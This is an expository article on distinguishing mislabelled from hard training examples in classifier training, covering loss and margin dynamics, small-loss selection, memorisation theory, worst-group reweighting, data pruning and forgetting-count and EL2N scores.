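# Telling mislabelled training examples from hard ones by how a model learns them

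## What are mislabelled and hard examples, and why do they look alike during training?

In supervised classification, a program learns to sort inputs into classes from training examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label that names its class. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that training tunes until the outputs agree with the labels. Almost any large training set contains mislabelled examples, whose labels are wrong, and hard examples, whose labels are right but whose inputs are so unusual or intricate that the network learns them late. People who maintain the data usually want to correct or drop the mislabelled examples and keep the hard ones, but a network in training responds to both in much the same way. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in the training dynamics,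 the record of a network's outputs on each example throughout training.

### From logits to loss

A classifier with $k$ classes gives every input $k$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training compares the probabilities with the assigned label $y$, usually through the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ shrinks. After each small batch of examples, an optimiser shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's loss. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and training often runs for a hundred or more epochs.

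The margin, another summary of the same outputs, is the logit of the assigned label minus the largest logit of any other class, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. A positive margin means the network currently predicts the assigned label.

Suppose a model gives a photograph logits of 4 for "bird", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the assigned label is "bird", the loss is 0.14 and the margin is 2. If it is "dog", the loss is 2.14 and the margin is −2. Both measures depend only on the logits and the assigned label, so a bird mislabelled "dog" and a correctly labelled dog of an unusual breed get the same loss and margin if their logits are the same.

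### Wrong labels, hard inputs and cases in between

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines a mislabelled example as one whose assigned label does not match its input. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that vision researchers have used as a standard test since 2012, contains many. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows one labelled "pier" that depicts a suspension bridge and a cliff. A text example comes from *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022), which used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. In the paper's training data, the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" was labelled "negative".

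A hard example is correctly labelled, but the network learns it late or unstably. Some examples are hard because they are rare, such as the dog of an uncommon breed that Pleiss and colleagues contrast with a golden retriever catching a frisbee. Others are complex, which for Maini and colleagues means that they belong to a group that takes a more complicated function, or more examples, to learn. In a mix of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the photographs would be the complex group. An example can also be hard because it is close to a class boundary. The first half of one sentence in SST-2 describes the cold exercise a film might have been, and the second half describes how moving the film is. This sentence would be a hard example if it were labelled "positive", since half of its vocabulary is negative, but in the data of Maini and colleagues it was labelled "negative", so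 it is mislabelled.

An example is ambiguous when more than one label is defensible. One ImageNet picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, which are all ImageNet classes. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's held-out validation images deserve more than one label. A film review that praises the cast but pans the script is also ambiguous if the only choices are "positive" and "negative".

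### How labels go wrong

To test a method for finding wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they often take a fairly clean dataset and corrupt it themselves. The result depends on the kind of corruption. If $\eta$ is the share of labels to change, uniform (or symmetric) noise moves an example to each of the $k-1$ wrong classes with the same probability, $\eta/(k-1)$. Asymmetric noise follows a fixed pattern of confusion between classes, for instance by moving some of the tigers to "cheetah" and none to "CD player". Unlike these two, instance-dependent noise depends on the individual picture, so a blurred tiger in long grass is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one.

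Asymmetric noise can be much harder to learn through than uniform noise at a similar rate. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with five classes. With 50% uniform noise, half of each class keeps its correct label and 12.5% gets each wrong label, so the correct label leads by 37.5 percentage points. If 45% of each class is instead labelled as one neighbouring class, the lead is only 10 points.

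Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, generate instance-dependent noise by training a network on clean data, deleting the true class from its predictions for each image, and drawing the wrong label from the probabilities that remain. The mistakes then fall on classes that the image resembles. Human mistakes look more like these than like random ones. For example, one ImageNet snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, a species that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

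### Two pulls on one image

Pleiss and colleagues attribute the high loss of a mislabelled example to conflicting gradients. An example's gradient is the direction and strength with which it pushes the parameters. With the cross-entropy loss, an example pushes the logit of its assigned class up with strength $1 - p_y$ and every other logit down with strength $p_i$. For the bird labelled "dog", with the logits from before, its own update raises the "dog" logit with strength 0.88 and lowers the "bird" logit with strength 0.87.

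All images share the model's parameters, so an update on one image also affects the model's outputs for others. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class. In every epoch, thousands of correctly labelled birds raise the "bird" logit for anything with a beak and wings, including a bird mislabelled "dog". The mislabelled image is used only once per epoch to raise its "dog" logit, so that logit stays below its "bird" logit for a long time.

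The mislabelled image has more relative influence later in training. Once the network gives the labels of ordinary bird images a probability near one, those images contribute almost nothing to the weight updates, while the mislabelled image still contributes at nearly full strength. The network can then fit its label by using some detail that only this image has. This is called memorisation, which means that the network predicts the given label because the example is in the training set, and would not have predicted it from the other examples alone.

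An image of a rare dog also has a high loss, but for a different reason. Its label is right, so updates from other dogs help the model learn it, but only as far as those dogs resemble it. Updates from golden retrievers do little for a hairless breed. If the rare dog's ears and outline look more like a cat's, updates from the cats also work against it. The model may end up memorising this image too.

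The logits of mislabelled and hard examples do differ on average during training. Pleiss and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and averaged the logits over 50 images each of easy dogs, hard dogs and birds labelled "dog". For hard dogs, the "dog" logit rose above all others, though by less than for easy dogs. For the mislabelled birds, the "bird" logit stayed highest for most of training. Scores such as AUM, the margin averaged over epochs, use this difference, but single images vary more than averages over 50. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, Maini and colleagues found that the network learned a large share of the mislabelled examples at the same time as correctly labelled ones.

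Other measures of the network's output show the same overlap. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Early in training, correctly labelled and mislabelled images have similar entropy. Later the groups separate on average, but a correctly labelled harmless mole can still resemble a mole mislabelled "melanoma" too closely for entropy alone to tell them apart reliably.

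### What networks learn first

Networks can fit wrong labels, so a low loss at the end of training is no evidence that a label is right. This means one can't find the mislabelled examples just by training to the end and seeing which examples remain wrong. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on it. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels, training accuracy reached 95.20%. Fitting the random labels did not take drastically longer than fitting the true ones.

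Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. When the researchers randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they fit the noise.

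The effect can be large. In their medical benchmark, Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary network on tissue images with half of the labels replaced by wrong ones chosen uniformly at random. Test accuracy peaked at 93.8% but averaged 52.3% over the last five epochs. With the same amount of instance-dependent noise, it peaked at only 76.6%, which suggests that networks don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones.

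The small-loss rule relies on this order. It treats the examples with the smallest loss early in training as correctly labelled and trains only on those. Han and colleagues built the best-known version, which trains two networks together. In each batch, each network learns from the examples that have the smallest loss under the other. Both networks start with the whole batch, and over ten epochs the share of examples dropped rises to the noise rate, which the method assumes is known. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels changed to a neighbouring class, accuracy rose from 56.5% with ordinary training to 87.6%.

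*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) derives one of the conditions the small-loss rule depends on, which is roughly that examples in each class must get the right label more often than any particular wrong one. It also notes that losses may not be comparable between examples with different labels, and proposes ranking examples within each class by their mean loss over training.

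The larger difficulty is that a network can be slow to learn an example whose label is correct. Arpit and colleagues showed that networks learn shared patterns first, and a correct but rare example has few patterns in common with others. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a large loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that the example comes from an underrepresented group and the network has not yet had a chance to learn from it. In the second case, the selection rule perpetuates the problem, because the network never learns an example that is never selected. The paper's method subtracts an amount from each example's average loss, and this amount is larger for examples that have been selected less often. Neglected examples are then selected occasionally, which shows whether their loss falls.

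Ma and colleagues observed the failure in a set of skin-lesion images with seven classes of very unequal size and 20% instance-dependent label noise. The method of Han and colleagues kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of two small classes, and accuracy on those classes was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, against 80.0% for a network trained on the full noisy set. At 50% noise, enough of the suspicious examples were mislabelled that discarding them helped, and the method reached 65.7% against 55.4%.

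### How common wrong labels are

The share of wrong labels varies widely between datasets. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and 3.8% of the images showed no ImageNet class. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed the 400,000 scanned pages of the standard benchmark for document classification. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared CIFAR-10's test labels with about 50 human votes per image. The widest survey is still *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and paid crowd workers to check them.

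| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation) | photographs, 1,000 classes | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP | scanned documents, 16 classes | about 10.5% | Larson and Leach |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (test) | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% | Northcutt and colleagues |
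| IMDB (test) | film reviews | 2.90% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.8% | Guo |

The figures from Northcutt and colleagues are best read as lower bounds, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Their ImageNet figure was about 6%, half the rate from the full re-annotation. Most of the figures in the table are for test or validation data, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training labels. RVL-CDIP is an exception, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

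Some labels are also neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agree for 86% of images on whether the original label is right. One gives an error rate of 11.1%, the other 15.7%. 725 IMDB reviews count as errors in the table, but the five crowd workers reached no majority for any answer on 552 of them. Many of these are probably ambiguous.

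Discarding every example that a classifier finds implausible would remove correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones. Guo examined the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all get wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% have a wrong label and 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognises, and so hard in the plain sense. The algorithm of Northcutt and colleagues flagged 275 CIFAR-10 test images, but crowd workers upheld the original label for 221 of them. The false alarms across their ten datasets include an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit.

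If those 275 had been training images, deleting them all would have removed 54 mislabelled images and 221 correctly labelled ones, some of which may have been the only pictures of their kind. Keeping them all would have let the network memorise the 54 wrong labels. A mislabelled bird should be removed or relabelled and the rare dog should be kept, but both have a loss of 2.14, so the loss alone can't tell us which is which.

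## Why does a model's robustness depend on telling them apart?

A classifier is robust if its accuracy holds up when conditions get worse. For example, some training labels may be wrong, or the test data may contain a different mix of inputs from the training data (distribution shift). The classifier may also do well on average but badly on a minority group, or someone may alter an input slightly to cause a mistake (an adversarial attack).

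Discarding hard examples mainly lowers a model's accuracy on minority groups and on shifted data, while keeping mislabelled ones mainly lowers its average accuracy and makes it easier to attack. A filter that removes every high-loss example, whether hard or mislabelled, may therefore improve one kind of robustness and damage another.

### The cost of discarding hard examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model often has to memorise some of its training examples to be as accurate as possible. A class can contain many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed in different poses and surroundings. In a long-tailed dataset, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. When the model has only one example of a rare subpopulation and can't work out its label from the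 rest of the training set, it has to memorise that label.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, and 100 uncommon breeds each make up 0.1% of all photographs. Each breed has a probability of about 0.37 of appearing exactly once in the training set, so about 37 breeds do. If the model can get these breeds right only by memorising their single examples, memorising those 37 photographs adds about 3.7 percentage points to test accuracy.

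Suppose there are also 37,000 oddities, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 37 of them will be in the training set too, and memorising them adds less than 0.004 points. But nobody can tell the useful photographs from the useless ones, because each is the only one of its kind in the training set. Memorising all 74 does almost no harm, while dropping them loses 3.7 points.

Feldman proves a general version of this, in which a singleton is an example that is alone in its subpopulation:

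$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons not fitted}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. In the example it is about 0.0005, and 74 times 0.0005 gives the same 3.7 points. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and a model that does not fit them has an error about 7 points higher than necessary.

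The argument still holds if some labels are wrong, as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other. If a tenth of the 37 useful photographs are mislabelled, a model that memorises them all still gets about 33 of the breeds right. But if a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, the model can infer the right label from similar examples, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

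This limits what any method for finding wrong labels can do. If a bird is mislabelled "dog", thousands of correctly labelled birds are evidence of the mistake, but if a picture is the only one of its kind, the training set contains no evidence that its label is wrong. Feldman also assumes that benchmark datasets have few wrong labels, an assumption that looks less safe since Volkov and colleagues re-annotated ImageNet. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

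Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They scored each example by the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. Computing this exactly would take millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they then compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

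About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The gap is modest, but the removed images included mislabelled ones, and removing those probably helped accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, some memorised training images each raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 points. There were 1,015 such pairs of training and test images, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Some pairs were near-duplicate photographs, so the benefit of memorisation for truly new images is probably smaller.

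Mislabelled examples also get high memorisation scores, so the score can't be used as a filter. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that the useful examples, unlike the mislabelled ones, help the network classify at least one test example. Measuring that takes thousands of training runs, more than most people who want to clean a dataset can do.

Rare examples may have other benefits. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorised rare features in new ways. A later section describes how keeping examples with variable training records improved performance on shifted data.

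### The cost of keeping wrong labels

Fitting wrong labels sometimes lowers test accuracy surprisingly little. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped 30% of the training labels at random in two image datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, it is to tell whether the hair in a celebrity portrait is blond. With ordinary training, average test accuracy fell from 96.9% to 89.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.2% to 85.8% on CelebA. The drop can be much larger, as it was on the tissue images of Ma and colleagues, and depends partly on how early the network learns the wrong labels, which a later section covers.

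Researchers call overfitting benign when a network fits wrong labels and still does well on test data. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed that such a network can be very easy to attack. If the network has learned to output "dog" for a mislabelled image of a bird, an attacker who wants it to misclassify a similar bird can alter that bird's picture to look more like the mislabelled one.

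They prove this for data that lie in clusters, each containing a single class. If the training set is large enough, every cluster contains at least one wrong label. A network that fits all the labels is then wrong at some point in every cluster, and every other input in the cluster is within one cluster diameter of that point. With $c$ equally common clusters and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, $(c/\eta)\ln(c/\delta)$ training examples are enough to put a wrong label in every cluster with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples give a 95% chance. Collecting more data at the same error rate raises that probability. The theorem matters in practice only if the clusters are tight, because moving an input across a wide cluster changes it visibly.

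Sanyal and colleagues generated images by adding random pixel noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was strong, the network could fit the wrong labels. Over a range of flip rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose steeply. Most of the successful attacks produced images close to mislabelled ones in the network's internal representation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, error under attack also rose much faster than ordinary test error as the share of wrong labels grew.

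*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the function it should learn is robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger result than that of Sanyal and colleagues, but its experiments indicate that natural labelling mistakes do less damage than uniform noise. Networks trained on correct labels are vulnerable too, so cleaning the labels is not a full defence.

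Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a network on inputs that an attack has altered. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 labels, and 994 of these were random. But about 9,000 labels were random, so the network still fitted most of them.

With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network also failed to fit unusual images that were correctly labelled. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 92.77% after training against weak attacks and 81.62% after training against stronger ones. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the unfitted images, and show misclassified test images next to very similar training images that the network had failed to fit. Adversarial training keeps the network from fitting some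 wrong labels, but it does not separate them from rare examples, so the network becomes harder to attack and less accurate on rare inputs.

### How worst-group methods amplify wrong labels

The small-loss rule drops high-loss examples, but researchers who want to improve accuracy on minority groups often give such examples more weight.

In Waterbirds, only about 5% of the training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a network can do well by relying mostly on the background. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 72.6% on waterbirds with land behind them. This was the worst-group accuracy, meaning the lowest among the four combinations of bird and background. Under a distribution shift that made the four combinations equally common at test time, the same network's average accuracy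 would be about 85%.

Just Train Twice trains a network for a limited time and collects the training examples that it misclassifies. It then trains a second network, counting each of those examples many times. The method doesn't need background labels for the training images, but it does need a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 86.7%, and the average gain over four datasets was 16.2 points. The method works because minority examples are overrepresented among the first network's mistakes. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the mistakes.

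Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst loss over a range of possible test distributions instead of the average loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$. Another version, CVaR DRO, needs no groups and minimises the average loss of a fixed fraction of examples, those with the highest losses.

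All of these methods help when the labels are right, but a few wrong labels can dominate the training. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply that the first network misclassifies about 55 of every 1,000 Waterbirds training images, including 10 or 11 waterbirds on land. If 200 of the 1,000 labels are flipped at random and the first network has learned only the common patterns, it also misclassifies nearly all of those 200. If each misclassified example then counts 20 times in the second network's training, the wrong labels have a total weight of about 4,000 and the correct ones about 1,600, so the second network learns mostly from wrong labels.

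Oh and colleagues observed this collapse when they flipped 20% of the Waterbirds labels. The worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 84.6% to 6.0%, and its average accuracy was 13.5%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so the network had largely learned the labels backwards. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that newer methods do better. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, by the share of training labels flipped.

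| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | Oh and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | Oh and colleagues |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | Oh and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | Jo and colleagues |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | Jo and colleagues |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | Jo and colleagues |

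Group DRO loses most of its advantage even though it uses the group of every training image. Knowing that a bird has land behind it does not help determine whether its label is right.

END, the method of Oh and colleagues, gives extra weight to images with high entropy rather than high loss. Entropy does not depend on the assigned label, so an ordinary landbird mislabelled "waterbird" has a high loss but low entropy, at least until the network memorises the label. END uses a noise-resistant loss to discourage this memorisation. As the previous section described, entropy is a weak detector of wrong labels. That is an advantage here because the method should find minority images without also selecting mislabelled ones. On noisy Waterbirds data, up to 30% of the images END selected came from minority groups, which make up 5% of the training set.

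KNN-RAD changes labels to agree with those of similar examples. Jo and colleagues found that this fails when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. As they raised the share of flipped labels in those groups from 10% to 60% and left the other groups clean, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Once most of a minority image's neighbours have wrong labels, copying their labels makes the labelling worse.

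POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, still reached 78.3% at 60% noise. It uses a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. Within each class, it finds the closest overall match between the training images and the validation images from minority groups. A training image that fits this match badly gets little weight, as happens to a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird", because it doesn't look much like a real waterbird on land.

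The clean validation set is essential because when more than half of a group's labels are wrong, the training labels alone can't reliably show which ones are right. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a carefully labelled set with known groups, and its method gave nearly all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero. When the annotation budget is small, the paper recommends spending more of it on the quality of that set.

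### What pruning does to the worst class or group

Data pruning removes part of a training set to save computation, usually by ranking the examples with a score. Most studies of pruning report average accuracy, which can hide large losses in individual classes. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) examined accuracy class by class in *DRoP*. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, ranks examples by how much the probability of the assigned label fluctuates during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy in some tests, but when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed entire classes, mostly those that were difficult for the network. Pruning with forgetting counts or EL2N, which the next section explains, gave less uneven accuracy across classes but rarely improved much on training with the full dataset.

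Vysogorets and colleagues propose class quotas instead. Each class keeps a share of its examples proportional to its error rate on held-out data, and those examples are chosen at random. A class with 60% accuracy therefore keeps four times the share of a class with 90% accuracy. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised the accuracy of the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

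Wrong labels could undermine these quotas by raising a class's error rate. In RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, letters are mislabelled far more often than résumés, so quotas based on error rates would probably keep a larger share of the letters, and with them more wrong labels.

Minority groups within a class are harder to protect, because whoever prunes the data may not know they exist. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets in which a misleading feature, such as the background, predicts the label. Scores from training dynamics tended to rank minority examples as difficult. On Waterbirds, ranking by forgetting counts found birds on mismatched backgrounds with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking.

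Keeping only the easiest examples would therefore remove much of the minority groups. Keeping the hardest ones made the selected data less biased in some cases, but it did not reliably make the trained network more robust. Subsets of 10% that gave similar average accuracy also differed widely in worst-group accuracy.

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) selects a new subset of the training data in every epoch. Classes with a higher total loss get more places in the subset, and within a class, examples with a higher loss are more likely to be selected. With 10% of the data, the method improved on full training by more than 1% on imbalanced datasets. To guard against wrong labels, it caps each example's loss at the highest loss that the untrained network had on that class. The cap stops a few extreme losses from dominating the selection, but examples at the cap are still the most likely in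 their class to be selected, so mislabelled examples can keep getting in.

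## Why do forgetting counts and early error scores rank wrong labels as the most valuable data?

A forgetting count is the number of times a network misclassifies a training example it had previously classified correctly. EL2N measures how far the network's early predictions are from the example's label. Researchers devised both scores to decide which examples to keep when pruning a dataset, reasoning that a network learns most from difficult examples. This works reasonably well when nearly all the labels are right, but when many are wrong, the mislabelled examples are usually the most difficult, so both scores rank them as the most valuable.

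### Counting how often a network forgets

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) asked whether something similar happens within a single task, since each batch of examples changes the parameters and may undo what the network learned from earlier batches. They defined a forgetting event as the network classifying a training example correctly at one presentation and incorrectly at the next.

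Their algorithm stores two numbers for every example, both zero at the start: the current count, and whether the network was right the last time the example came up. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Check whether the network classifies each of them correctly.
3. Add one to an example's count if the network was right last time and is wrong now.
4. Store the new result and update the parameters on the batch.

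Checking the whole dataset after every update would take too much computation, so the algorithm checks each example only when it is presented in training. Its count is a lower bound because it misses any forgetting and relearning between two presentations.

The table shows four invented examples over eight presentations, where 1 means that the network predicted the assigned label.

| Example | Record | Forgetting events |
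|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 01111111 | 0 |
| Rare dog, correctly labelled | 01010111 | 2 |
| Bird labelled "dog" | 00010101 | 2 |
| Bird labelled "dog", never learned | 00000000 | 0, treated as infinite |

The rare dog and the first mislabelled bird have the same forgetting count, although their records are different. The network first gets the rare dog right at the second presentation, is right five times out of eight, and makes no mistakes after the fifth presentation. It first predicts the bird's wrong label at the fourth presentation, does so only three times, and its predictions are still changing at the end. The count doesn't reflect when the forgetting events happened or how long the network was wrong in between. Toneva and colleagues break ties at random, so a ranking by forgetting counts is as likely to put the bird above the rare dog as below it.

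The last bird has no forgetting events because the network never learned its label. Its count alone would make it look as easy as the ordinary dog, and pruning would remove both. To prevent this, Toneva and colleagues treat examples that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often, which puts them at the top of the ranking. This rule makes sense for clean data, where such an example is probably very hard. In a noisy dataset, it gives the highest possible value to mislabelled examples that the network never learns.

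### What forgetting counts show on CIFAR-10

Toneva and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, in five runs with different random starts. In every run, it learned the same 15,628 of the 50,000 training images (31.3%) and never forgot them. The share of such "unforgettable" images was 91.7% for MNIST and 7.6% for CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10.

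The counts were fairly stable across runs. The correlation was 0.89 on average between two single runs, and 0.98 between the totals of two sets of five runs. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, the researchers applied shuffled versions of the updates to a copy of the network. With these updates, no image had more than two forgetting events, and most averaged fewer than one.

Retraining after removing the images with the lowest forgetting counts left test accuracy about the same until 30% of CIFAR-10 was gone. Removing 35% lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell much faster when images were removed at random.

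Another experiment by Toneva and colleagues helps explain why the unforgettable images are dispensable. They took 5,000 unforgettable images and 5,000 that the network had forgotten at least once, and trained on the two sets in turn, 20 epochs at a time. While the network trained on the forgettable images, its accuracy on the unforgettable ones barely fell. Its accuracy on the forgettable images fell much more while it trained on the unforgettable ones. The forgettable images seem to contain most of what the network needs to classify the unforgettable ones, but not the reverse. Toneva and colleagues compare the forgettable images to support vectors, the few examples near a class boundary that fix its position in an older type of classifier.

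Toneva and colleagues tested whether the examples a network forgets more often are more valuable by removing one block of 5,000 images at a time from the full dataset. Over most of the range, removing blocks with higher forgetting counts hurt performance more, but the trend reversed among the most forgotten images. This suggests that some of those images were harmful, and the researchers suspected outliers and wrong labels.

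They then changed 20% of the labels at random. The most forgotten images were mislabelled ones, and the same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels. None of the mislabelled images was unforgettable, so the unforgettable images almost certainly have correct labels, at least under random noise. Pruning them therefore removes only correct labels and raises the share of wrong labels in the remaining data. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and pruning removes 30% of the data in this way, that share rises to 20/70, or about 29%.

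A high forgetting count is much harder to interpret than a count of zero. Toneva and colleagues added heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images without changing their labels, and the counts for those images looked much like those for mislabelled ones. In CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images are all pictures that occur more than once in the training set under different labels. One picture is labelled both "girl" and "baby", another both "mouse" and "shrew". A network gives nearly the same output for both copies, so it will usually be wrong about at least one of them, and learning one label tends to undo the other. Some of these labels are wrong, but "girl" and "baby" may both be defensible, which makes the picture ambiguous.

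### From the length of a gradient to EL2N

Forgetting counts need a long training run. On CIFAR-10, the ranking was reasonably close to its final order after 25 epochs and stable after 75. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) looked for a score that would work within the first few epochs. It began by asking how much a single example can affect, in one update, what the network learns about any other example.

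Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $j$, and let $g_*$ be the gradient of the loss on some other example. With learning rate $\eta$, one update moves the parameters by $-\eta \sum_j g_j$. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the other example by $\eta \sum_j g_* \cdot g_j$. Leaving out example $j$ changes that amount by $\eta\, g_* \cdot g_j$, whose size has a limit:

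$$|\eta\, g_* \cdot g_j| \;\le\; \eta\, \lVert g_* \rVert \, \lVert g_j \rVert$$

The factor $\eta \lVert g_* \rVert$ is the same whichever training example one leaves out, so only the length of $g_j$ matters for ranking. An example with a short gradient can't have much influence in this update. The GraNd score (short for gradient norm) is this length at epoch $t$, averaged over several training runs:

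$$\text{GraNd}_t = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t \rVert_2$$

The bound is a good reason to discard examples with low scores, but it does not show that examples with high scores are useful. Paul and colleagues note that long gradients may cancel each other out and contribute little. The bound also leaves out the direction of the influence, which matters for wrong labels. A bird labelled "dog" has a long gradient, but the update it produces tends to raise the loss on correctly labelled birds. In that case $g_* \cdot g_j$ is negative, but the inequality uses its absolute value, so harmful influence is treated the same as helpful influence.

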